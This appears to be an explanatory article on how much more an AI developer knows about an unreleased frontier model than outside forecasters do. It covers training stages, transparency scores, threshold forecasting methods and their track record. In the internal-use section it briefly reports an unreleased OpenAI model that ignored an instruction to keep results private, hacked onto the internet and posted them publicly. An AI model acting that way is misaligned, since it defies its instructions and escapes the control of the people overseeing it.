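# What an AI developer knows about its next model that outside forecasters do not

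## How a model is trained, and who can see what at each stage

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system near the limit of what current methods can produce. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models, and each model takes months of work on very large numbers of specialised chips. During that work, the company accumulates records of the text and code used in training, how fast the model's errors fell, the test results of unfinished versions, changes to the design, and the plan for what comes next. Few of these records leave the company before the model goes on sale, and some never do.

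People outside the company have to make decisions before training ends. A regulator may need to know whether the model will be able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. A rival government may care more about whether it will find security holes in software faster than anyone can patch them. Suppose that a company forecaster who has read the developer's non-public records and an outside analyst who has read only the news each estimate the probability of one of these outcomes, on the same day, for the same half-trained model. (An outside analyst is anyone who forecasts a model without access to those records, which includes most regulators and evaluators.) How much wider is the analyst's uncertainty, and which missing records account for it? No published study appears to have measured the whole difference, so an answer has to come from partial evidence.

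Insiders are also uncertain about an unfinished model, so their error bars never shrink to zero. An error bar is the range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, and the standard deviation measures its width. The shared error is the part that remains even for someone who has every record, and it can be large. Anthropic had all of its own records when it assessed the risks of an unreleased model, which it calls "Model 2", in August 2026. It still wrote that it was less confident than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer picked up improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

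### The line that a forecast is about

Most of these forecasts concern a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers a response when a model reaches it. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 the company slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's "critical" threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. The company said it would still release the model broadly, but at first only trusted testers would get the strongest cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

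Even with access to the model in August, OpenAI could say only that it "cannot rule out" that the model had crossed the threshold. An outsider forecasting the same crossing months earlier could hardly have given more than a probability. The threshold can also change. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023, so a forecaster has to guess how the threshold will be worded as well as what the model will be able to do.

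### From the plan to the product

Before the expensive run begins, the developer chooses the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections), its size, its data and its compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations that training will use. Engineers try these choices out on models far smaller than the one they intend to build. Their main measurement is the loss, or log-perplexity: the average error of the model's predictions of the next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one, on text that the engineers kept out of training. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

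$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

A lower loss is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, while one that gives each a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39.

From a series of trial runs the engineers can fit a scaling law, a curve that relates loss or test scores to compute, model size or amount of data. A common form is

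$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is compute, $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute gets under, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are numbers that the engineers estimate from the trials. Take $\alpha = 0.05$ for illustration. Ten times the compute then multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. The developer has a curve for its own data and its own design. An outsider has to borrow one from published work on other models and hope that it carries over.

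Trial runs also measure efficiency. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the operations, then a run of $10^{26}$ operations is equivalent to one of $3 \times 10^{26}$ under the old method, and the larger number is the run's effective compute. Outsiders can roughly estimate the $10^{26}$ from chip purchases and a data centre's power supply, but they can learn almost nothing about the factor of three this way. For example, Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. Outsiders who were predicting AI progress before the laws were published used the wrong scaling curve.

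Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training proper, comes next. The model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text and code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes from this simple process and that the more varied techniques applied afterwards mostly harness it. If he is right, records of this phase should be very useful to a forecaster. The developer can check the falling loss against the scaling law week by week. It also knows which sources the model is learning from, in what proportions, and what the engineers have filtered out. An outsider may be able to tell that a large data centre is running at full power, but this is weak evidence of a big pretraining run, since the same chips can serve customers or run experiments. Developers typically guard pretraining metrics as trade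 secrets, as Hindustan Times noted in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI departed from this practice in November 2026, when it published loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5.

During the training run, engineers periodically save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that they can test. This lets the developer measure some of what it would otherwise have to forecast, but the results can be hard to interpret. A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so a poor score on a hacking exercise may mean that it lacks the skill or only that nobody has yet trained it to show the skill. Outsiders don't see the checkpoints or the test results unless someone leaks them.

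Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. The developer knows which tasks it picked, how much compute it used on them and how far the scores rose. A trained model's test performance depends on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, scaffolding and compute that testers use to draw out its abilities. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it work through many steps and call on other programs. Two teams testing the same model can get different scores, and the developer's team usually has more compute and more practice. An outsider at this stage has job advertisements, occasional remarks by executives and whatever can be inferred about the company's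 priorities from its last model.

Then employees start to use the model, often well before customers do. They have it write code, run experiments and attack test systems, and the company learns how it behaves on long, real tasks. Some of this reaches the public as selected figures. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of its internal code, and OpenAI disclosed that it had increased the share of computing power going to internal AI coding a hundredfold in six months. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports both figures. Incidents become public more slowly. One unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later. Two months before the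 disclosure, it had celebrated the same model's mathematics without mentioning any misbehaviour.

Governments receive some records from this stage. Under California's SB 53, the largest developers must report on the risks of internal use every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". The reports go privately to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, where a single science advisor reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but companies opposed the clause and it was dropped in negotiation. As Transformer points out, the law sets no minimum for what the reports must contain, so even the advisor may learn little.

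Release is the last stage, and it now happens in steps. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a limited set of "trusted partners" to allow time for capability assessments. The public launch followed on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, 2026). Anthropic tested its Mythos model internally and with a very small outside group before a limited launch in April 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). So some outsiders can test a model weeks before others. Once anyone can test it, outsiders can measure what it can do instead of forecasting it. But the developer still keeps private most of the records of how it built the model, which an analyst would want for forecasting the next one.

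| Stage | Records the developer gains | What an outsider can observe then | When the record becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and small trial runs | Scaling laws for its own data and design; efficiency gains; planned size and compute | Chip purchases, data-centre construction, hiring, research papers | Some methods appear in later papers; planned compute seldom does |
| Pretraining | Loss curve, data mixture, actual compute, faults and restarts | Data-centre power use, licensing deals for data, executives' hints | Usually never; OpenAI's loss figures of November 2026 are an exception |
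| Checkpoints | Test scores of unfinished versions | Nothing, barring a leak | Rarely, apart from some open research models |
| Post-training | Choice of tasks, compute spent on them, scores before and after | Hiring, purchases of specialist data, executives' statements | In outline at release, if at all |
| Internal use | Performance on real work, incidents, results with safeguards off | Leaks, selected figures, occasional showpiece results | Weeks or months later for what the company chooses to disclose; private reports to California |
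| Release | Full evaluation results, customer usage | The model itself, plus the company's published evaluations | A summary at or near release; seldom enough detail to repeat the tests |

### What developers publish

The most systematic check on the last column is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, each covering whether the company discloses a particular fact about its flagship model or its own practices. Forecasters would want to know several of these facts, including the size and domain mix of the training data, the compute used for the final run and for the experiments before it, the training stages, and the capabilities the developer targeted in post-training.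 The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, lists six companies that earned no points for information about the model itself, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and xAI. That category includes the model's size and architecture, so an outsider who has used one of these companies' models for a year may still not know how big it is.

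Companies publish many evaluation results, commonly in a model card or system card that accompanies a release, but Wan and colleagues found that they often gave little insight into their methods and too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the answers will score too high, and an analyst who fits a trend line to such scores can't correct for it. Sometimes the document is late or missing. Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4, and Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 arrived after a significant delay, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

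The average openness score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, probably in part because the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs reported its training compute in 2024 ($6 \times 10^{23}$ operations) but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted in 2025 agreed to submit their own report, down from 74% the year before.

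Outsiders know even less about an unfinished model than any of these scores indicates. The Index grades what companies have disclosed about flagship models already on the market, and it gives points for matters such as water use and whistleblower protection that don't help forecast capabilities. For a model halfway through pretraining, nearly every answer about its data, compute and test results would be blank. The scores also stop at December 2025. Since then, OpenAI has published its loss figures, which cover 13 models according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), and Anthropic has described Model 2 in a risk report. Both disclosures add to what outsiders know, but each company chose what to disclose and when, and Hindustan Times found no comparable loss figures from any other developer.

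### How long the gap lasts

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model in March 2023. During those months, its staff knew that the model was "qualitatively more intelligent than one might have expected", which Buck and Anders say they would have liked to know. The company's reasoning work stayed private for longer. Its first product was o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering, and released in September 2024. An early form of the work, under the name Q*, existed at least ten months earlier, by November 2023.

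Of the two delays, the o1 delay probably hurt forecasters more. In late 2022, an outsider could at least expect a larger successor to GPT-3.5 and extend the existing trend to it, but in early 2024, even a careful extension of the pretraining trend would have left out a new source of improvement.

Delays had shortened by the spring of 2026, at least for capabilities. Anthropic published evaluation results for Mythos one month after its employees began to use the model. Outsiders also had a little warning. An accidental data leak revealed on 26 March that the model existed, and Anthropic then acknowledged that it was testing something that represented a "step change" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). A phrase like that should lead analysts to raise their estimates, but they can't tell from it by how much or in which fields.

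Buck and Anders put the whole advantage of working inside a frontier company at about two and a half months, meaning that Buck would be roughly indifferent between having an employee's access and learning everything two and a half months sooner than he otherwise would. This is a personal guess, though he reports that it is close to the median view of the company staff he has asked. He talks to those staff all the time and hears the rumours, so an analyst in a foreign ministry would presumably be further behind. The estimate measures how useful the access is for making AI go well, so it covers safety techniques and the trustworthiness of colleagues as well as capabilities. Buck ranks secrets about algorithms and architecture lowest by this measure, partly because open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, are not far behind the closed ones. Someone whose only job is to forecast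 a threshold crossing might well rank those secrets higher.

Buck and Anders attribute the short delay to competition, since a company that holds back a finished model loses customers to one that does not. They expected the delay to grow again if one developer got far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals. By November 2026 the delay did seem to be growing, but apparently because of safety concerns. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

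This is testimony from people who are worried, and it doesn't include a test score or a model's name, so "far more powerful" could describe gaps of quite different sizes. Some public evidence supports it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. An outsider can infer a minimum level of mathematical ability from these results, but to infer anything about cyberattack or biology, they must also assume that a model's skills improved together.

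If companies do hold models back, the seven- and ten-month intervals are poor guides to the future, because both ended in a release. When Anthropic described Model 2 in August, it had no plans to release it externally, so forecasters may never be able to check their estimates of that model against a product. Delays before training also make timing harder to estimate. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security work. An analyst who had dated that run from the delivery of the chips would have been wrong, with no public sign of the mistake until the company mentioned the delay.

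Not everyone inside a company can see the full record. Companies restrict access to some projects, and Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive. Employees also have no special view of other companies' work. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most people expected, including staff at American AI companies. The source of a leak or an anonymous quotation may therefore have seen only part of the record. An engineer on the pretraining team might know the loss curve to three decimal places but not what the reinforcement learning team plans to do with the model, so the engineer's forecast would lack some of the same information as an outsider's.

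## Making an outside estimate from public evidence

An analyst who has none of these records can still estimate the probability of a crossing. The analyst defines exactly what would count as one, extends a public trend to the date in question, and sets the error bar by checking how far off similar forecasts have been. Setting the error bar is the hard part, because the public trend has turned upwards twice since 2024, and both times people inside a company had a good idea why before anyone outside did.

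### What would count as a crossing

The question "Will the next Claude be dangerous at hacking?" is too vague for an answer to be judged right or wrong. A usable forecast specifies the model, the date, the test, the elicitation that testers may use, and the passing score.

The date matters because the best models improve quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, it would rise about eight points between the end of a model's pretraining and its release if the delay were seven months, as it was for GPT-4.

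The choice of test also matters, because models with the same general score can have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models do better on software engineering, and worse on mathematics, than one would expect from their general score. A forecast about cyberattacks therefore needs results from a test of cyber skills.

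Elicitation can matter even more. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a deliberately simple scaffold, with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. With the best public scaffold, the same model solved 62.2%. These results differ by about 29 percentage points, so a forecast is ambiguous unless the analyst says which setup it assumes.

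The pass mark is the hardest part of the estimate because companies define their thresholds in words. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model could reach the "high" level for biological and similar weapons by giving people with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully better help in making such a weapon. The analyst can forecast either the company's announcement that a model has reached the level or a test score that stands in for the level. An announcement depends on what the company chooses to measure and admit, and the company may drop the category, as OpenAI did with persuasion in April 2025.

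A score is easier to check but can stop being informative. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model solved all 35 challenges the company used from Cybench, a public benchmark of hacking competition tasks, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer learn enough about frontier models from Cybench. To judge whether the model had reached its threshold for automating AI research, the company relied mostly on its staff's daily experience with the model, which outsiders cannot repeat.

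### From a forecast to a probability

Once the analyst has a median forecast and an error bar, the probability of a crossing is

$$P(\text{cross}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T - \mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

$T$ is the threshold, written as a score on the chosen test or index. $\mu$ is the median forecast, meaning the analyst thinks the true score is as likely to fall above it as below. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, so the fraction is the distance from the forecast up to the threshold, in standard deviations. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share above the threshold.

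With a threshold of 160 on some index, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Median forecast $\mu$ | $\sigma = 3$ | $\sigma = 6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | 5% | 20% |
| 160 | 50% | 50% |
| 165 | 95% | 80% |

Doubling the error bar quadruples the probability when the median is five points below the threshold, and lowers it from 95% to 80% when the median is five points above. The derivative shows that this holds in general:

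$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial \sigma} = \varphi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. The height and $\sigma^2$ are always positive, so the sign depends only on whether the threshold is above or below the median. More uncertainty pulls the answer towards 50% from either side.

So an outside analyst who hasn't seen the developer's records shouldn't always be more alarmed than a company forecaster. If the two have the same median, the analyst should give a higher probability to the model crossing a threshold that looks remote, and a lower probability to it crossing one that looks nearly certain. If the median is exactly at the threshold, both will say 50%, regardless of how much more one of them knows.

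Percentage scores can't go above 100, so a bell curve fits badly near the top of a test. The analyst does better to work with log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, or with an index that has no ceiling. If past forecasts missed mostly in one direction, the analyst should also move $\mu$ by the average miss before measuring the spread, because widening $\sigma$ alone would add as much probability on the wrong side as on the right one.

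### Predicting hard tasks from easy ones

The scaling laws that developers fit to their trial runs predict performance from compute, which outsiders usually don't know for a frontier model. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) describe a four-step method that starts from public test scores instead.

1. Collect the scores of many public models on standard tests. They used 77 models from 21 families, a family being a set of models of different sizes from one developer. The tests covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming and a few other things.
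2. Run a principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the largest, roughly an average of all the tests, for nearly 80% by itself. The other two leaned towards reasoning and towards programming.
3. Take a harder task and fit an S-shaped curve that relates success on it to these three factors:

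$$Y = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha)\right)},$$

   where $Y$ is the share of the task that a model gets right, $S_1$ to $S_3$ are its factor scores, and the $\beta$s and $\alpha$ are numbers fitted to the data.
4. Put a stronger model's factor scores into the curve and read off the prediction.

Within each model family, factor scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The lines differed between families because some developers get more ability out of the same number of operations. Ruan and his co-authors propose that families differ only in this efficiency. If so, a single curve can relate factor scores to performance on hard tasks for all of them.

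In their main test of this, they fitted the curves to the 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the results of the other 30. The predictions worked well even on tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent", meaning that success seems to appear suddenly at some size. With many models plotted, the apparent jump was a steep but smooth curve. For agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, they held out the top tenth of models on two benchmarks and accurately predicted GPT-4's results from models that scored more than ten points lower. An ordinary scaling law could not have done this, because it requires a model's compute, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's. But the agent result rests on only two held-out models on one benchmark and one on the other.

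Ruan and colleagues ran a better check in September 2024, when they compared the fitted curves they had published in May with 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1. The curves still fit. This rules out the most obvious worry, that they had picked the curves to suit the data, at least for models four months newer.

The analyst can't apply this method directly to an unfinished model, because it requires the model's scores on the easy tests and none are public. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size, and that the analysis fits quirks of the particular tests along with real ability. His alternative, which separates size from ability and allows for measurement error, predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately. His data come from one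 leaderboard, but his objection is a reason for wider error bars on threshold forecasts than Ruan's results alone would suggest. A test of whether a model can help with bioweapons is likely to be quite unlike the school mathematics and common-sense puzzles used to derive the factors.

### Extending the trend for agents

Pimpale and colleagues, based at Apollo Research and the MATS training programme, filled the gap by first forecasting the general score itself. Their preferred method has two stages. They take the models that were the best available when they came out and draw a straight line through general ability against release date:

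$$s = a\,t + b,$$

where $t$ is the date and $s$ is the general score. Then they fit an S-curve from general score to success on a particular benchmark, this time with all the models. To make a forecast, they read $s$ off the line for a future date and put it into the curve.

They tried two measures for $s$, the largest factor from the Ruan method and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two models' answers and pick the better one. A model's rating rises when it wins a comparison, and rises more when it beats a highly rated model. Elo has no ceiling and exists for nearly every public frontier model, but a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, which keeps changing.

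To compare methods, the researchers sorted 38 models by date into four groups. They fitted each method to only the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the fitting data and repeated. The table gives the typical miss on frontier models across six benchmarks, in percentage points. Each figure is a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more.

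| General score used in between | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Largest common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better forecasts than compute in both two-stage methods, which helps outsiders because release dates are public. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects better training methods as well as bigger training runs. But the sample of frontier models is small, and some of the test periods lasted only two months, so forecasts that reach further ahead may have larger errors than these tests found.

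Knowing a model's general score would not remove the error. When the team used models' actual general scores to predict individual benchmarks, the typical miss was still 6.8 points with the common factor and 8.0 with Elo. Those figures cover all models, not only frontier ones, so they can't simply be subtracted from the figures in the table. But they suggest that a company insider with good early measurements of general ability would still miss by several points on a particular test.

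In February 2025 the team used models' release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. They expected 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench with the best known elicitation, and 54% and 55% with the simple scaffold. They also expected 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where 0 is the starting code and 1 is the level of human experts. The data for that forecast involved little elicitation.

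The best scores at the end of 2025 were 80.9% on SWE-bench, 82% on Cybench and 1.13 on RE-Bench, according to Epoch AI's review of a separate forecasting survey. The SWE-bench forecast was six points too high, the Cybench forecast was 16 points too low, and the RE-Bench forecast missed most of that year's progress. The forecasters had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because the method did not account for reasoning models such as o1.

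If the analyst in the Cybench case had chosen 80% as the pass mark and taken $\sigma$ from the backtest (9.5 points), the median forecast of 66% would have been $(80-66)/9.5$, or about 1.5, standard deviations below the mark. The formula would then have given a 7% probability of a crossing, which did occur. Doubling $\sigma$, which would have been reasonable for a forecast 11 months out, raises the probability to 23% with the same median.

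The team also forecast when scores would reach 90%. For SWE-bench Verified they said March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* gives Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as 93.9%, so the central date was close. For Cybench they said December 2026, with an interval starting in April 2026. Mythos Preview got a perfect score on a subset of the challenges that month, so the crossing fell at the early edge of the interval or before it. Scores on RE-Bench reached experts' level about a year before the central date but within the interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of almost eight years was likely to contain the actual date, but it is too wide to be much use to a regulator.

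### How well outsiders have done

The survey that Epoch AI reviewed asked 421 people, around the start of 2025, to forecast that year's AI progress. Most were fairly junior people with some experience in AI, and as a group they expected rapid progress. Their median forecasts can stand beside the statistical ones:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
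|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a good record for a year in which some scores more than doubled. Some forecasters also had newer information than the second column shows. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%, and the organisers updated the reference figures a few weeks into the survey.

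On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the survey medians had a root-mean-square error of about 12 points, and Cybench accounts for two thirds of the squared error. On average, the medians were 6.6 points too low. For a new test with the same 66% median and 80% pass mark as the Cybench example, an analyst using this record would raise the median to about 73% and use a $\sigma$ of about 10.5 for the remaining spread, which gives a 24% probability of reaching the pass mark. Four benchmarks from one year are weaker evidence than they appear, though, because a fast year for AI raises all the scores together.

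Forecasters who gave reasons for their low Cybench forecasts often hadn't extended the existing trend. Many also thought that companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores because they might bring scrutiny. The same concern would apply to any dangerous capability. An outsider has to forecast both what a model can do and what its developer will report, and an error in either forecast looks the same in the data.

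The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025, which is much closer to what a regulator wants to know. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity going from low to medium, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk going from medium to high. All three increases happened. (OpenAI deleted the persuasion category, so nobody could score the question about it.) The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. These three forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored.

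The forecasters who were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath did no better than chance on the closest thing to a real threshold, though three related questions are too few to show that people are bad at such forecasts. On biology, many of them focused on whether a model could help invent a new kind of threat and overlooked the other way to reach the rating, which was to give useful help to people with little training. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met that second condition. So the error came from misreading the threshold as well as from misjudging the trend.

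Other outside forecasts have also mostly been too low. In February 2023, one forecaster used published scaling laws to predict GPT-4's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. He estimated the model's training compute, used that to predict its loss, and converted the loss to a test score with a straight line fitted to older models. He predicted 79.4%, above the existing record of 75.2%. OpenAI reported 86.4% in its technical report the next month.

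The forecaster considered a seven-point miss a good result. A reader objected that he should have counted wrong answers, since the score was nearing its ceiling, and by that measure he had predicted about 50% more mistakes than GPT-4 made. The reader has the better argument for threshold work, where a drop in failures from 21% to 14% can matter more than a rise in score from 40% to 47%. GPT-4 had finished pretraining six months before the forecaster published, and by then OpenAI had made its own advance predictions from smaller models.

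Professional forecasters haven't clearly done better. In November and December 2025, a panel of experts forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, and the institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

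The test was small, however. A reader's comment under the post points out that the set had 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. Luck on two or three problems would move the score by 13 to 20 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute also has evidence that doesn't depend on this set. In a September 2025 paper, it found that both subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at forecasting world events, had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, including MMLU.

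An analyst can reasonably raise a median forecast by a few points on this evidence, but a larger correction would be risky. The statistical method and the survey both overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, probably the most closely watched of these tests, and the survey was almost exactly right on two others.

### When the trend breaks

All of these methods rely on the next year looking roughly like the last few. That assumption failed in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year after that, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Someone who extended the old trend for a year would have been eight points too low from the change in slope alone. In a separate analysis of four measures of progress, Epoch AI found that reasoning models also brought a one-off jump, though one of the measures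 showed no acceleration.

A more recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. In the system card, Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, the AECI, which it fits to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. One reader estimated from the card's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the earlier trend of about 15.7 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months instead of two.

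The text of the card gives no AECI score for either model, so the eight points are only a reading from a graph. The text does give a slope ratio. Anthropic drew one straight line through its best models up to a breakpoint and another through those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. Across three breakpoints, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Any ratio above 1 means that progress sped up, but the wide range leaves the size of the change quite uncertain.

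A later figure supports the reader's estimate. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line through Anthropic's earlier models, which rises 13.6 points a year, or about 2.3 points in two months. Together, these give a rise of about eight points from Opus 4.6, as long as Opus 4.6 was near the line. The agreement isn't perfect, because the steepest of the fitted slopes, about 67 points a year, would imply a rise of 11 points over the same two months.

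Anthropic's own error bars for the model are large, mainly because the company ran short of hard tests. The index places models and benchmarks on one scale, so a model's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. If nearly every test is too easy for the model, high scores show that its ability is above the tests' difficulty but not by how much. The company also warns that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks would raise or lower the result. This part of the uncertainty is shared error, since the people who built the model have it too.

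Suppose an analyst in February had wanted to estimate the probability that Anthropic's best model would pass 160 by early April. Extending the trend from 153 gives a median of 155.6. Earlier models had stayed close to the trend line, so a $\sigma$ of 1.5 points might have seemed generous. With that value, the formula gives a probability of 0.2%, which rises to 7% if $\sigma$ is 3.

The analyst could also keep the narrow error bar and add a separate chance that the trend breaks:

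$$P = (1-q)\,P_{\text{trend}} + q\,P_{\text{break}}.$$

If $q$ is 10% and a break adds 5.8 points, the answer is about 8%. The 10% is an assumption, and two breaks in about 19 months are too few to estimate $q$ well. But leaving $q$ out is the same as setting it to zero, which is much harder to defend.

Not everyone accepts that this was a break. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that the model is roughly where one would expect given its larger size and the time elapsed, but added that the renewed ability to increase size was "effectively a trend break". This distinction is of little use to an outsider, because the size was not public. Anthropic's next releases don't settle the question. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was about one point above the old trend line, and in May, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Opus 4.8 had not advanced the frontier beyond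 Mythos Preview either. If those are smaller models, as seems likely, they are weak evidence of what the next large one will do.

The jump also looks bigger in cybersecurity, the field that prompted Anthropic to restrict access. Epoch AI combined about 15 public cyber benchmarks into a separate index, and Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on it. The 5.8 points on Anthropic's general index correspond to about five months. The two indexes have different errors, so the two-month difference may not be real. An analyst who had forecast general ability correctly could still have expected this level of cyberattack ability to arrive later than it did.

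Anthropic says it interviewed the people involved and traced the gains it could identify to specific advances that human researchers made without much help from AI. It gave the details to external reviewers but withheld them from the public as too sensitive. Those details would help outsiders decide where to start the next forecast. If the advances carry over to later models, the trend line should start from the new, higher level. If the gain came mostly from a larger model, the next result depends on how much Anthropic increases the size again.

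## Unknown compute and architecture

Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Mythos Preview or the compute used to train it. Analysts can still estimate a closed model's training compute, sometimes to within a factor of two or three, if they have good evidence about the chips. There is far less public evidence about a model's design and training methods, and outsiders usually account for them with a single guess about how much more efficient training becomes each year.

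Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, sets out two formulas for compute. The first starts from the hardware:

$$C = n \times p \times u \times t.$$

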